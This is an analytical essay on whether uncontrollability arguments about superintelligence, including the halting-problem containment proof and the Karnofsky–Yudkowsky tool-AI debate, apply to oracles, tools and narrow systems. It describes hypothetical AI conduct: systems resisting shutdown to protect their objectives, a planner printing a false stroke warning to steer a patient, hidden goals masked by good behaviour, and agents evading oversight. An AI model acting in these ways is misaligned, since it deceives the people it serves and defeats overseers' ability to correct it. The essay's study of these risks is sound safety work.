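# Whether arguments that superintelligence is uncontrollable apply to tools, oracles and narrow systems

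## The claim that superintelligence cannot be controlled, and why tools may be an exception

A superintelligence is an artificial intelligence that clearly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built one, but many leading AI companies have said they intend to within the coming decade. Several researchers argue that humans could not, even in principle, reliably control such a system. These uncontrollability arguments rest on quite different assumptions. Some apply to any sufficiently powerful program, while others apply only to a machine that has goals, acts in the world by itself, or rewrites its own code. The difference matters because people can also build, or try to build, AI systems that surpass every human but only answer questions, only forecast, or know only one field. An argument that depends on a property such a system lacks gives no reason to think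 the system is uncontrollable.

The definition above is based on what a system can do, as is that of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who describes a superintelligence as "smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) starts from Bostrom's wording but describes superintelligence as a hypothetical agent, and its formal definition requires a machine that can act on the external world according to what its program computes. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2023) writes that it is the combination of autonomy, generality and high capability that would let machines replace people wholesale, and a system may have some of these without the rest. A machine that could answer any question better than any human, and did nothing else, would be a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition but perhaps not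 by that of Alfonseca and colleagues.

### What control can mean

Controlling an AI system may mean being able to prevent it from doing harm, direct it to do what people want, or correct or stop it once it is running.

Alfonseca and colleagues use the first meaning. They call a machine containable if some strategy stops it from acting on the world whenever there is reason to predict harm to humans, and lets it act otherwise. The second condition keeps the problem from being trivial, since anyone can make a computer harmless by sealing it off completely. As they point out, its builders would then forgo the benefits they built it for.

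*On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022) illustrates different meanings of "control" with a passenger who tells a self-driving car, "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control, the car brakes at once, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it waits for a safe spot on the shoulder. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a restroom and drives on to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for a command and stops at a gym because it calculates that the passenger could use a workout. Explicit control may get the passenger killed, while delegated control may do the passenger only good but leaves the car to decide what to do. Yampolskiy defines the control problem as how humanity can remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence, so a solution must provide safety, control and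 benefit together. He also holds that partial safety does not count where human survival is at stake. Some of his disagreement with his critics comes from this very high standard.

Work on the third meaning often uses the term corrigibility, which means that the system follows a human overseer's instructions and does not improperly influence the overseer. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define a strict variant called shutdown instructability and show that it implies proper shutdown, continued human autonomy and the avoidance of harm to the user. So a strict enough version of the ability to stop a system also implies much of the first meaning. The condition about influence matters for machines that only talk, because an off switch is little use if the machine can persuade its operator never to press it.

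The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, defines "loss of control" as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Based on evidence published before December 2025, the report concludes that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation. Yampolskiy has since cited a 2026 incident, in which about 700 AI agents coordinated on an unsanctioned message board, as early evidence that AI systems can evade oversight. Because those systems were agents, the incident is only indirect evidence about systems that answer questions or make forecasts.

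### Two senses of "impossible"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI safety researcher, noticed that he and others used "impossible" to mean either that someone had proved a thing impossible, given certain axioms, or to mean "I can't see any way to do that". Yampolskiy, who quotes the remark, tries to establish impossibility in the first sense, with mathematical proof where he can find it. He also surveyed earlier writing on whether the control problem is solvable and reports finding no rigorous argument on either side.

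The main result of Alfonseca and colleagues is an impossibility in the first sense. No single procedure can take any program and its input and always decide correctly whether running it will harm humans. Hardin (2026) uses the second sense in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, a press release from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale technological risks. According to Hardin, leading experts warn that "we do not know how to control superintelligence were it to be created". This is a claim about present knowledge, and a good idea next year could make it false.

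A proof is more durable, but it applies only to systems that satisfy its assumptions. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge made this point against the theorem just described in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). CSER accepts that nobody can write a checker that works for every program, but denies that this makes each particular program unpredictable. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then halts is entirely predictable. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. To extend their result from programs in general to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues must also assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to run any program, and engineers might build a capable system that cannot.

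Press accounts have tended to leave out the assumptions. The Max Planck Society's headline, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, is much stronger than the finding described beneath it, that no single algorithm can determine whether an AI would harm the world.

A system that an impossibility proof doesn't cover may still be unsafe. CSER warns that complex programs can have unintended consequences even where nothing in principle prevents people from foreseeing them. In its weaker sense, "impossible" means that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence. That claim doesn't rest on assumptions that a tool could fail to meet, so whether anybody knows how to control a superhuman question-answerer has to be settled separately, through designs and experiments. Failure so far is modest evidence either way. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher whom Yampolskiy quotes,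 holds that early failures to solve a problem reveal little about its difficulty unless they also produce proofs of impossibility.

### Three families of argument

The first family of arguments is based on the limits of computation. Its premise is that no general procedure can tell which programs will do harm, and its conclusion is that no procedure can guarantee that a sufficiently general machine will not. The second is based on unpredictability and self-change. Its premises are that humans cannot foresee what a mind far beyond theirs will do, and that if it alters itself, what they verified about it earlier may no longer hold. Yampolskiy is the chief advocate of the second family, though he also draws on the other two.

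The third family of arguments starts from conflict with a system that has goals. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, a sufficiently capable machine with a fixed objective will act in advance to secure that objective, including by acquiring resources and defending itself against interference. Such a machine need not bear humans ill will to come into conflict with them, since those who might switch it off are an obstacle to its objective.

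### Oracles, tools, predictors and narrow systems

Four kinds of system might escape some or all of this.

An oracle is a system that can act only by answering questions. For example, a chemist might type "Will this compound dissolve in water?" into a sealed computer, which prints a reply. A system can be an oracle whether or not it has goals. It might give the answer best supported by the evidence, or it might pick whichever answer will get the chemist to do something.

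Tool AI computes and reports results, and leaves people to choose and carry out actions. A navigation program that lists three routes and their travel times is a tool in this sense, as long as a human picks the route and drives.

A non-agentic predictor estimates what is true or likely and does not choose its estimates for their effects. A weather model, for example, does not put the chance of rain at 70 per cent in order to make people carry umbrellas. Such a predictor may well make predictions about agents. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) bases its whole proposal on the distinction between honestly predicting what agents will do and being an agent that makes predictions in order to influence outcomes.

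A narrow system is competent in only one field, whether or not it pursues goals there. For example, a program that beats every human at Go pursues a goal, but that goal concerns only the game. Because the program outperforms all humans in its field, it is also a narrow superhuman system, which is very different from a superintelligence.

The categories overlap. A non-agentic predictor that only answers questions is also an oracle. An oracle that could answer questions on every subject better than any human would meet the capability definition of superintelligence, even if it did nothing else.

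### Whether the recommendation is consistent

Some of the people who argue most strongly that superintelligence is uncontrollable also favour building powerful tools. The show notes to *Don't Build Gods*, a 2026 interview with Yampolskiy on the podcast The Great Simplification, describe safe general superintelligence as a mathematical impossibility. They also report that he wants developers to concentrate on narrow, task-specific AI, and give protein folding as an example. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) warns that humans could irreversibly lose control of superintelligent agents, and proposes a non-agentic system called Scientist AI as the remedy. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* begins by praising innovative AI tools, then calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific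 consensus on safety and control as well as public support. If people cannot control what is smarter than they are, anyone who favours building a tool smarter than people needs to explain why it would be an exception.

It is consistent to claim that superintelligence cannot be controlled but tools can, provided that the arguments against control rest on something besides superior intelligence. Not all of them do. One opinion that Yampolskiy collects is that humans could not control superintelligences because these would, by definition, be smarter than humans and therefore beyond their understanding. Anyone who accepts that reasoning should also worry about a superhuman drug-design program, at least within drug design.

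Yampolskiy's own case is more limited. He confines his 2022 analysis to what he considers the likely worst case, a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself, and he calls a static program for playing tic-tac-toe fully controllable because people can verify its source code. He reasons that whoever could control the hardest case could also control the easier ones. That seems right, but a proof that nobody can control the hardest case would not show that the easier ones are uncontrollable, and he leaves most of those for future work. So he does not contradict himself when he recommends narrow tools. Still, being able to control a tic-tac-toe program is poor evidence that people could control a system that outdoes every biologist alive.

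Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that the danger comes from combining superhuman capability with agency. They give the example of a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be highly intelligent but cannot act on the world. They mention several ways to weaken the combination, such as confining a system's knowledge to one domain, restricting its actions or limiting how far ahead it can plan. Their main proposal is instead to keep the system's knowledge broad and remove its goals.

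Yampolskiy would give up generality, whereas Bengio and colleagues would keep it and give up agency. If superhuman breadth alone makes a system dangerously unpredictable, their Scientist AI is still a worry. If having goals about the world is enough to cause conflict, a narrow system with such goals is also a worry. To settle which systems an argument applies to, we have to identify the properties it depends on. Five come up often: goals about the world, power to act, persistence across tasks, generality and self-modification.

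Even if the recommendation is consistent, it may not be enough. Yampolskiy expects that advancing technology will eventually force people to face the hardest case anyway. Bengio and colleagues concede that someone could turn their non-agentic system into an agent by asking it how to achieve a goal, following its advice, and continually feeding it observations of the results.

### How developers train a modern model

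Whether a system has goals depends heavily on how developers trained it. They first train a general-purpose model on an enormous body of examples to make predictions, typically of how a passage of text continues. They then refine it by reinforcement learning, rewarding outputs that people prefer or, in fields such as mathematics and programming, outputs that pass a check, and penalising the others.

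Bengio and colleagues argued in 2026 that either stage of training can introduce goals that no designer specified. A model that learns to predict human writing plausibly learns to imitate human drives, including self-preservation. Rewarding the model for pleasing human evaluators then favours outputs for their effect on people, which moves it away from simply reporting what is likely. If this is right, a developer who sets out to build a predictor may end up with a system that has goals of its own, even if the product is still called a predictor. Earlier researchers on oracles mostly tried to contain a superintelligence that was already fully formed. Bengio and colleagues instead want to train the system so that it is highly unlikely to develop preferences in the first place.

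## What separates a tool from an agent

An agent selects its outputs for the effects they will have on the world, whereas a tool leaves the choice of actions to people. In practice, though, people use "agent" to refer to several traits that usually occur together in humans but often occur separately in software.

### Five properties

A system has goals about the world if it chooses its outputs based on how it predicts they will change things outside the computer. A chess program's goal isn't about the world, because the scores it gives positions don't depend on anything about the room, the opponent or the power supply.

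A system has the power to act if its outputs change things outside the computer without a person approving each change. Words on a screen are a borderline case. They may persuade a reader, so even an oracle has some influence, but the reader still decides what to do.

Persistence across tasks means that memories, plans or goals from one task affect what the system does in later ones. Fixed parameters don't count, since every task starts from the same point. Generality means competence in many unrelated fields without retraining. Self-modification means that the system changes its own program or parameters, as opposed to its developers releasing a new version.

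Each of these properties can occur without the others. A welding robot that repeats a fixed sequence of movements has only the power to act. An address book has persistence. A text predictor with frozen parameters has generality, since it can continue a passage about tax law as readily as one about whales. A program that rewrites its own slow sorting routine while it runs, then discards the rewrite, has self-modification without persistence.

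A system can have a goal about the world without the other properties of an agent, though this is the hardest property to imagine alone. For example, a sealed program that answers questions about a single drug could pick whichever wording is most likely to get the patient to take it. The program would have this goal even though it keeps no record of the patient afterwards and the patient decides whether to take the drug.

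### Where published definitions disagree

"Tool AI" is Holden Karnofsky's term. He apparently introduced it in 2011, after a conversation with Jaan Tallinn, according to *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Tallinn was a supporter of the Singularity Institute, the research charity where Yudkowsky worked. Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained the idea at length in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) and criticised the institute for neglecting it.

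Karnofsky describes two programs that both start by calculating which action A would maximise some parameter P, given an existing data set D. The tool then summarises the calculation for the user, including A's likely intermediate outcomes and other actions that would score well. The agent executes A. His example of a tool is Google Maps, which scores several routes and displays the best one. Drivers who dislike that route can change a setting and get another, and tricking them into taking the first would serve no goal of the program's.

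Bostrom made finer distinctions in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). His oracle only answers questions, while his genie can also act, carrying out a command and then waiting for the next. His sovereign keeps acting in the world without waiting for commands, pursuing open-ended objectives by its own judgement. He uses "tool" for a system that is not designed to pursue goals.

Aguirre treats artificial general intelligence as the combination of three properties, each present to a high degree: autonomy (acting without direction from people), generality (coping with a wide and changing range of tasks) and intelligence (skill at mental work). He counts an AI as a tool if it lacks a high degree of at least one of these properties and people can control it to a degree that matches its capability. By this definition, a drone that outraces every human pilot could be a tool, because it can only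 race. By Karnofsky's definition, it is plainly an agent, because it executes its own choices. A law that permitted "tool AI" would therefore permit or forbid the drone depending on which definition it used.

Writers also disagree about whether ability is part of agency. Aguirre treats intelligence and autonomy as separate. Bengio and colleagues (2025) hold that a system's degree of agency depends partly on what it knows and how well it reasons, as well as on what it can do and how strongly it pursues goals. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, as summarised in Fourie's *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026), describe an agent by its autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, two of which are mostly about ability. If ability counts as agency, every superhuman system is somewhat agentic, including one that only predicts.

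Fourie classifies agency by its nature (moral or legal), mode (individual or collective) and locus (human or non-human), which gives eight combinations. A corporation, for example, is a collective, legal, non-human agent. He regards individual, legal, non-human agency as controversial but worth considering for advanced AI, because courts may struggle to attribute a system's actions to any particular person when it pursues subgoals that nobody gave it. The typology is relevant to deciding who is responsible for harm, but it provides no test for whether a given program selects its outputs for their effects.

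Some definitions of AI exclude tools. Karnofsky complained that Omohundro's 2008 paper on the drives of AI systems takes "artificial intelligence" to mean a system with goals that it tries to accomplish by acting in the world. Defining AI this way doesn't show that engineers can't build a superintelligent tool. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler observed that researchers had typically assumed a superintelligent system would play the role of a mind in a rational, utility-directed agent. If an uncontrollability argument starts from such a definition, we have to check whether it still works without it.

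### Six cases

The table below applies the five properties to ordinary versions of six systems. One row mentions a scaffold, which is ordinary software that calls a model repeatedly and turns the model's outputs into actions.

| System | Goals about the world | Power to act | Persistence across tasks | Generality | Self-modification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | No; it scores board positions | No, unless someone connects it to a playing site or a robot arm | No | No | No |
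| Route planner | No; it scores routes | No; the driver drives | Slight, such as saved addresses | No | No |
| Protein-structure predictor | No; it estimates a shape | No | No | No | No |
| Theorem prover | No; it searches for a valid proof | No | Slight, if it stores earlier results | No | No |
| Text predictor | Not by design, though training may introduce some | No, unless a scaffold supplies it | No, unless a scaffold stores its outputs | Yes | No |
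| Planner that prints a plan | Partly; it ranks plans by their predicted outcomes | Only through the person who follows the plan | No | Depends on the range of plans | No |

A chess engine can examine billions of move sequences and beat every human alive, so neither heavy search nor superhuman skill is enough to give a system goals about the world. The same calculation can also serve either a tool or an agent. Karnofsky's example is Watson, IBM's quiz-playing program, which could display its candidate answers with a score for each, or speak the top one as a contestant on *Jeopardy!*.

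The "no" entries for goals may seem arbitrary, because an observer can describe anything as pursuing a goal. Karnofsky concedes that one could fit a utility function, a numerical score for how good each outcome is, to whatever Google Maps does. A reader's comment in *Superintelligence 16: Tool AIs*, an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter, suggests a good answer. If Google Maps has a goal, it is to arrange the pixels on the user's screen so that they show the shortest route. That goal doesn't favor one state of the world over another if the pixels are the same, so it doesn't cover whether the driver arrives. What matters for safety is how much of the world a system's goal covers.

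The last row is harder, because there the program ranks whole futures.

### The printed plan

Suppose a city asks a powerful planning program how to reduce traffic deaths, and it prints instructions for officials to carry out. Printing is all the program does directly, but to write the instructions it compared possible futures of the city and chose the ones that led to the highest-scoring future.

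Karnofsky holds that the decisive difference is that a tool prints its result instead of acting on it. Neither the calculation nor the report is an instruction to maximise anything in the world, so he calls it "a category error" to speak of the program as "wanting" a result. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), Yudkowsky calls Karnofsky's system a planning oracle and argues that it is much less safe than the English description suggests.

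Yudkowsky first objects to how the tool would search for plans. Karnofsky had sketched a program that loops through all possible actions, predicts the outcome of each and reports the action with the highest score. Yudkowsky points out that even Google Maps does not check every route, and that a planner for open-ended problems could examine only a tiny fraction of the possibilities. The plan it finds would then depend on both the scoring rule and the shortcuts the search takes, and people may understand neither very well.

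He then turns to how the planner reports its results to humans. If it reports that a certain DNA sequence will produce a protein that cures cancer, humans may be unable to verify even that the protein will fold as claimed. After having to take a dozen answers on faith, the developers will want to require understandable plans. To meet that requirement, the program might model the user, predict what the user would believe after each possible explanation, and select an explanation on that basis. It would then be choosing its outputs for their effect on a person.

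Yudkowsky borrows an example of what could go wrong from a commenter, Viliam Bur. A patient asks a program for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program answers that the patient will soon die and that nothing can prevent it, so the patient commits suicide. This outcome meets the request, because the disease is gone at no cost, and it also makes the prediction true.

Whether a planner would ever give such an answer depends on what its prediction step predicts, which Karnofsky's sketch leaves ambiguous. The step could predict what happens if people carry out an action, or what happens if the program outputs it. A commenter pointed out this ambiguity under *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a repost of part of the essay. If U is the score of an outcome and E is the average over what the program predicts, a program of the first kind finds the action *a* with the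 highest E[U | people carry out *a*] and prints it. One of the second kind finds the output *o* with the highest E[U | the program prints *o*].

The two programs can give different advice. Suppose daily exercise would lower a patient's blood pressure by 12 points and a pill would lower it by 8, but the patient is only 10 per cent likely to follow advice to exercise and 75 per cent likely to follow advice to take the pill. The first program recommends exercise, because 12 is more than 8. The second recommends the pill, because that advice has an expected benefit of 6 points, compared with 1.2 for advice to exercise. The pill is arguably the better recommendation. But if a false warning of an imminent stroke would make the patient 95 per cent likely to take the pill, the expected benefit would rise to 7.6 points, and the second program would print the false warning.

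Karnofsky is right about the first program, which is a tool. It ranks plans by their effects, but it doesn't choose what to print based on the effects of printing it, so it gains nothing by deceiving the reader, getting its plan adopted or keeping itself switched on. The second program is an agent even though it can only print. The two might look identical from the outside for years, and a developer who wanted useful medical advice could easily build the second while believing it was the first.

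Yudkowsky is right that the first program may still be dangerous. Its scoring rule can leave out something people care about, and the best-scoring plan may then sacrifice it. He gives the example of two plans for rescuing his grandmother from a burning house, one of which destroys her music collection. A report that lists every consequence of a plan would never end, so the program must list the ones the reader cares about, which requires a good model of human values. Officials who follow forty pages they do not understand can carry out the plan and give it legal authority, but they contribute very little judgement. Yudkowsky wrote that he had tried to describe precisely what is gained when a human approves an AI's suggestion and had not made much progress. I think this is the most useful admission in the exchange, because the safety case for tools rests largely on what that approval adds.

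Karnofsky then proposed keeping the reporting step mechanical. His example was AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical specification of an idealised reward-maximising agent. One could compute AIXI's policy, print it with a fixed algorithm that has no utility function, answer questions about the policy's effects in the same way, and adjust the program until the policy looked safe. Yudkowsky answered that there would be nothing readable to print. AIXI predicts its sensory inputs by combining an enormous range of programs, which might represent the world in any terms, and its plans consist only of motor commands. He allowed that somebody might build a superhuman planner whose thoughts humans could read without any algorithm reasoning about what humans understand, but thought this would at least be hard.

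Karnofsky countered that software developers solve this problem routinely, as when Google Maps shows users a readable map rather than an unreadable dump of its calculations. Yudkowsky's counterexample was a blend of 107 algorithms that won the Netflix Prize, a competition to predict people's film ratings. Developments since 2012 favour Yudkowsky on this point. Karnofsky's argument applies to any AI in which programmers can separate the calculation from what follows it. But a modern language model uses the same network to write a plan and to explain it, and there is no line of code where programmers could replace "execute" with "report". Developers can still deny such a model the power to act, but that does not guarantee that it chose its words without regard to their effects.

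Karnofsky and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what software normally does. Karnofsky wrote that practically all of it can run as a tool. Yudkowsky listed programs that act without human approval, such as those that allocate a computer's memory or adjust a car's fuel mixture. People have strong reasons to automate the human step in a planner too. Karnofsky also made an underrated point about self-modification, which is that a tool could improve itself for a fixed number of rounds and then stop, producing a new tool. Self-improvement doesn't have to produce an agent, although someone would have to check that it hadn't.

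### Degrees of agency and how to measure them

Several of the definitions above treat agency as a matter of degree, while others set a threshold. Fourie reports that Barandiaran and Almendros require an agent to define its own boundaries, to have norms that come from its own conditions of existence, and to regulate its interactions with its surroundings, and that they conclude current large language models are not agents. This conclusion is not very reassuring, because a model could fail all three conditions and still select the sentence most likely to persuade someone to open a door.

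Even if agency comes in degrees, *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) advises against collapsing it into a single score. A frozen text predictor and a welding robot each have one of the five properties, so they would get the same score, but the same precautions are unlikely to suit both. A profile with a separate value for each property keeps the information that an uncontrollability argument needs.

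*The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026), by an independent researcher, attempts such a profile. It rates six contemporary systems from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions, using tests of observable behaviour. The main finding is that the systems could direct themselves during a task but were dormant between tasks. Persistence and power to act suit this kind of test because they show in what a system does, but goals are harder to test this way.

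The best recent experiment on goals is in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which also reviews two earlier behavioural measures. MacDermott and colleagues (2024) measure goal-directedness by how much it helps to predict a system's behaviour if we assume the system is maximising some utility function. Everitt and colleagues (2025) measure how fully a language model uses its abilities in pursuit of a task, and find that this is distinct from how well it performs. Their measure has to correct for ability because a system that keeps failing may have the goal but lack the skill.

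Arghal and colleagues argue that behaviour alone is not enough, since a system with a hidden goal might behave well whenever that served the goal. They therefore studied a model's internals as well as its behaviour. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, move through text mazes between 7 and 15 squares wide, one step at a time, and compared its moves with the best possible ones. Accuracy fell as the mazes got larger and had more walls. Rotating or mirroring a maze, or swapping the start with the finish, made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was following the task rather than a habit tied to the layout.

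When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the finish in every run. The experimenters then removed the door but left the key, now useless. The model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards it. Collecting keys would look like one of the model's goals to an observer who saw only those wrong moves. But the model may only have picked up an association from text in which keys usually matter, and we cannot tell which from its behaviour alone.

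The team also trained probes, small decoders that read information from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered a coarse map of the maze, with the approximate positions of the model and the finish, and some of the moves the model would make several steps later. The activity contained more of the map and the longer plan before the model wrote out its reasoning, and mostly information about the next move afterwards. So people can partly read a language model's planning from its internal activity, which provides some of the transparency that Karnofsky took for granted.

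This still falls far short of certifying that a system is a tool. The experimenters knew what to look for because they wrote the goal into the prompt and built a world small enough to compute the best move on every square. To show that a superhuman question-answering system has no goals about the world, researchers would have to rule out goals nobody had thought to test for, without being able to compute the system's best answers independently.

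## The argument from the limits of computation

In the 1930s mathematicians proved that no computer program can correctly answer certain questions about all other programs. Alfonseca and colleagues use that result to argue that nobody could contain a superintelligence. Their argument is the most rigorous of the uncontrollability arguments, and it depends least on what a superintelligence would be like.

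### The halting problem

A program that prints the numbers from 1 to 10 halts, but one that counts upwards from 1 until it reaches a negative number runs for ever. The halting problem is to find a single procedure that always determines correctly, in a finite time, whether any given program halts on any given input. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently proved that no such procedure exists.

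Suppose a programmer had a procedure, *Halt*, that could tell whether any program would halt on a given input. She could then write a program, *Contrary*, that takes the text of any program P and uses *Halt* to find out whether P would halt when run on its own text. *Contrary* loops forever if the answer is yes and stops if the answer is no. When she runs *Contrary* on its own text, it loops if *Halt* predicts that it will stop, and stops if *Halt* predicts that it will loop. *Halt* is therefore wrong about at least one program, and the same construction defeats any other procedure.

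If a program halts, running it for long enough will show that, but a program that is still running may be about to stop or may never stop. Even tiny programs can take a very long time to halt. Alfonseca and colleagues give examples using Turing machines, a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. One machine with only five internal states runs for 47,176,870 steps before it halts, and one with six states runs for more than 10^36534 steps.

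The halting problem is undecidable, which means that no single procedure answers it correctly for every program.

### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice showed that the same limit applies to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. His theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it has fewer than 100 lines, which anyone can check by counting.

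No checker can tell, for every program, whether it ever prints the word "poison", because such a checker would solve the halting problem. To find out whether a program T halts on an input I, someone could write a new program that runs T on I without displaying anything and then prints "poison". The new program prints the word exactly when T halts, so the checker's answer would also settle whether T halts. Computer scientists call this kind of argument a reduction. It works for other kinds of behaviour too, because a programmer can make almost any behaviour depend on whether T halts first.

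### The proof step by step

Alfonseca and colleagues replace printing the word with harming humans. They had already given the same proof in a 2016 preprint, and CSER points out that its core comes from Rice.

The argument starts with a function *Harm(R, D)*, where R is a program and D is its input. For a superintelligence, D would be the state of the world. *Harm* returns TRUE if running R on D would harm humans and FALSE otherwise. The check must not itself harm anyone, so any simulation of R has to run in isolation. A second function, *Control(R, D)*, calls *Harm*, then blocks the run if the result is TRUE and allows it if FALSE.

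The proof then uses a program called *HaltHarm(T, I)*, which has two steps:

1. Run the Turing machine T on the input I.
2. Run *HarmHumans()*, an explicit operation that harms people and takes a finite time.

T cannot hurt anyone during the first step, they reason, because a Turing machine is isolated from the external world. *HaltHarm* therefore harms humans if T halts on I, and otherwise never gets to the second step. In symbols,

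*Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I))* = TRUE if and only if T halts on I.

Anyone with a *Harm* function that worked for every program could use it to solve the halting problem. That is impossible, so nobody can have such a function.

To extend the theorem to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that its program R can simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any program it receives as data. They also assume that its possible inputs D include everything such a machine can run, and that its language contains *HarmHumans()*. R can then stay the same while D varies. Since D might contain *HaltHarm* with any T and I, no checker can decide for every D whether R will do harm. They conclude that containment is incomputable.

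This last step needs more than the ability to simulate. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark that a disciplined man with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine. CSER replied that we would hardly call people unpredictable in principle for that reason, because they choose which procedures to work through, and they choose for reasons. The reduction succeeds only if R runs *HaltHarm* whenever D contains it and carries out the harmful instruction when it gets there. A web browser can run any program that a page contains, but, barring bugs, a page can't make it wipe the hard disk, because the browser doesn't offer pages that operation.

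### Three premises and a payroll program

The argument has three premises:

- The machine can run arbitrary programs and acts on their results.
- One checker must give the right verdict in every case, within a finite time.
- A harmful action is available to the programs that the machine runs.

The argument doesn't assume that the machine has goals, remembers anything from one task to the next, or can change its own code. It does assume that the machine has some power to act, though one harmful operation is enough. It also assumes generality in the technical sense of being able to run any program, which is very different from competence in many fields. A bare interpreter for a simple programming language has this ability but contains no knowledge of any field.

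Suppose a chemical plant runs its payroll software on a computer that also controls a chlorine valve. Clerks can write pay rules in a small programming language with loops, and because of careless wiring, one instruction in that language opens the valve. A clerk writes a rule that searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the valve if it finds one.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, uses a program of this design, with a safe in place of the valve. The program is harmless if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have neither proved nor refuted. Tests of up to a million steps found nothing wrong with the program, but no test of that kind could prove it harmless.

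The payroll software satisfies all three premises, so containing it is incomputable in the same sense as containing a superintelligence. But the plant's engineers would contain it in an hour, by disconnecting the valve or limiting pay rules to ordinary arithmetic. The theorem cannot by itself explain why a superintelligence would be harder to control than payroll software.

Alfonseca and colleagues partly acknowledge this. They note that people run billions of programs on connected machines without proof that opening a smartphone app won't set off a nuclear war, yet are confident for all practical purposes that it won't. They doubt that this confidence would extend to a superintelligence, but accept that computability theory cannot settle the question. The doubt therefore needs another basis, such as the unpredictability that Yampolskiy adds to these theorems.

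### When the only output is text

The proof treats running T as harmless because T is isolated, so the program can affect people only through *HarmHumans()*. An oracle whose answers people read isn't isolated in this sense. Whether the theorem applies to it depends on whether an answer can count as a harmful action.

If no text is harmful, *Harm* is trivial for an oracle because it can always return FALSE. But if some answers are harmful, such as a working recipe for a nerve agent or a message that persuades its reader to do something terrible, then printing one of them serves as *HarmHumans()*. The online essay *The hard problem of hard alignment* describes a language model that simulates a Turing machine and prints a harmless sentence for each step. If the machine halts, the model prints a sentence that advocates violence. A checker that could determine whether any given language model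 would ever advocate violence would again solve the halting problem. The model in this example has no goals and only prints text.

In one respect, checking what a system writes is harder than checking whether it opens a valve. Pérez-Acle shows that anyone who keeps watching a program will eventually catch any violation of a rule such as "never open the safe", even though no procedure can identify every safe program. He contrasts this with a confidentiality rule, which requires a program's published report to read the same whichever of two secrets the program holds. No procedure can confirm every violation of this rule, or every case of compliance. Two reports that match so far may differ later, and one that seems to have ended early may only be slow. The same limits apply to a rule that every question must eventually get an answer. A question-answering service would plausibly have to follow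 both rules.

An oracle is also limited in the answers it can give. In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove that a system that may either answer a question or abstain cannot be accurate, trusted and human-level at once. They call a system accurate if it never answers wrongly, trusted if its users assume that it is accurate, and human-level if it can solve every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

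In the simplest version of Panigrahy and Sharan's proof, a test program asks the system whether the test program always halts. The program loops forever if the system answers yes, and stops at once if the system gives any other answer or abstains. An accurate system can't answer yes, because that would make the answer false, so the program stops. Anyone who trusts the system can therefore prove that the program halts, but the system can never give that answer. Panigrahy and Sharan derive a similar limit for systems that report calibrated probabilities, so expressing uncertainty doesn't avoid the problem.

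A system can fail the paper's definition of human-level reasoning and still be superintelligent, because it fails if it misses a single puzzle built around it, while a superintelligence only has to outperform people at essentially all tasks. The result also doesn't show that people would lose control of an oracle. It does limit the use of a trusted oracle as a safety checker, because the oracle would have to abstain on some programs that people can prove are well behaved.

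### A model that always halts

The theorem doesn't apply to a model with fixed parameters that reads exactly 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000 and answers yes or no. Such a model can't run arbitrary programs, because it performs the same finite sequence of arithmetic for every input and then stops. In principle, a checker could run it on every possible input and compare each answer with a rule for acceptable answers.

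The number of possible inputs is

50,000^1,000 ≈ 10^(1,000 × 4.699) = 10^4699.

A billion billion computers, each checking a billion billion inputs every second since the Big Bang, would have checked fewer than 10^54 inputs. The question is decidable, but nobody could answer it by checking every input.

A cleverer checker could use the model's structure, but it would not be guaranteed to do much better. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied transformer encoders, networks that read a whole text and can output a single verdict on it. They asked how hard it is to determine whether any text makes a given encoder output yes. If the text's length is limited, the question is decidable but NP-complete or harder, depending on how the limit is written down. For NP-complete problems, the running time of every known method explodes in the worst case as the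 problem grows.

If texts can be any length, the question is undecidable for some encoders with idealised arithmetic, even though each of them halts on every text. A system that always halts can therefore be impossible to check if it accepts infinitely many inputs. The question becomes decidable again if numbers are stored in a fixed number of bits, as they are on real computers, but answering it still takes an enormous amount of computation in the worst case.

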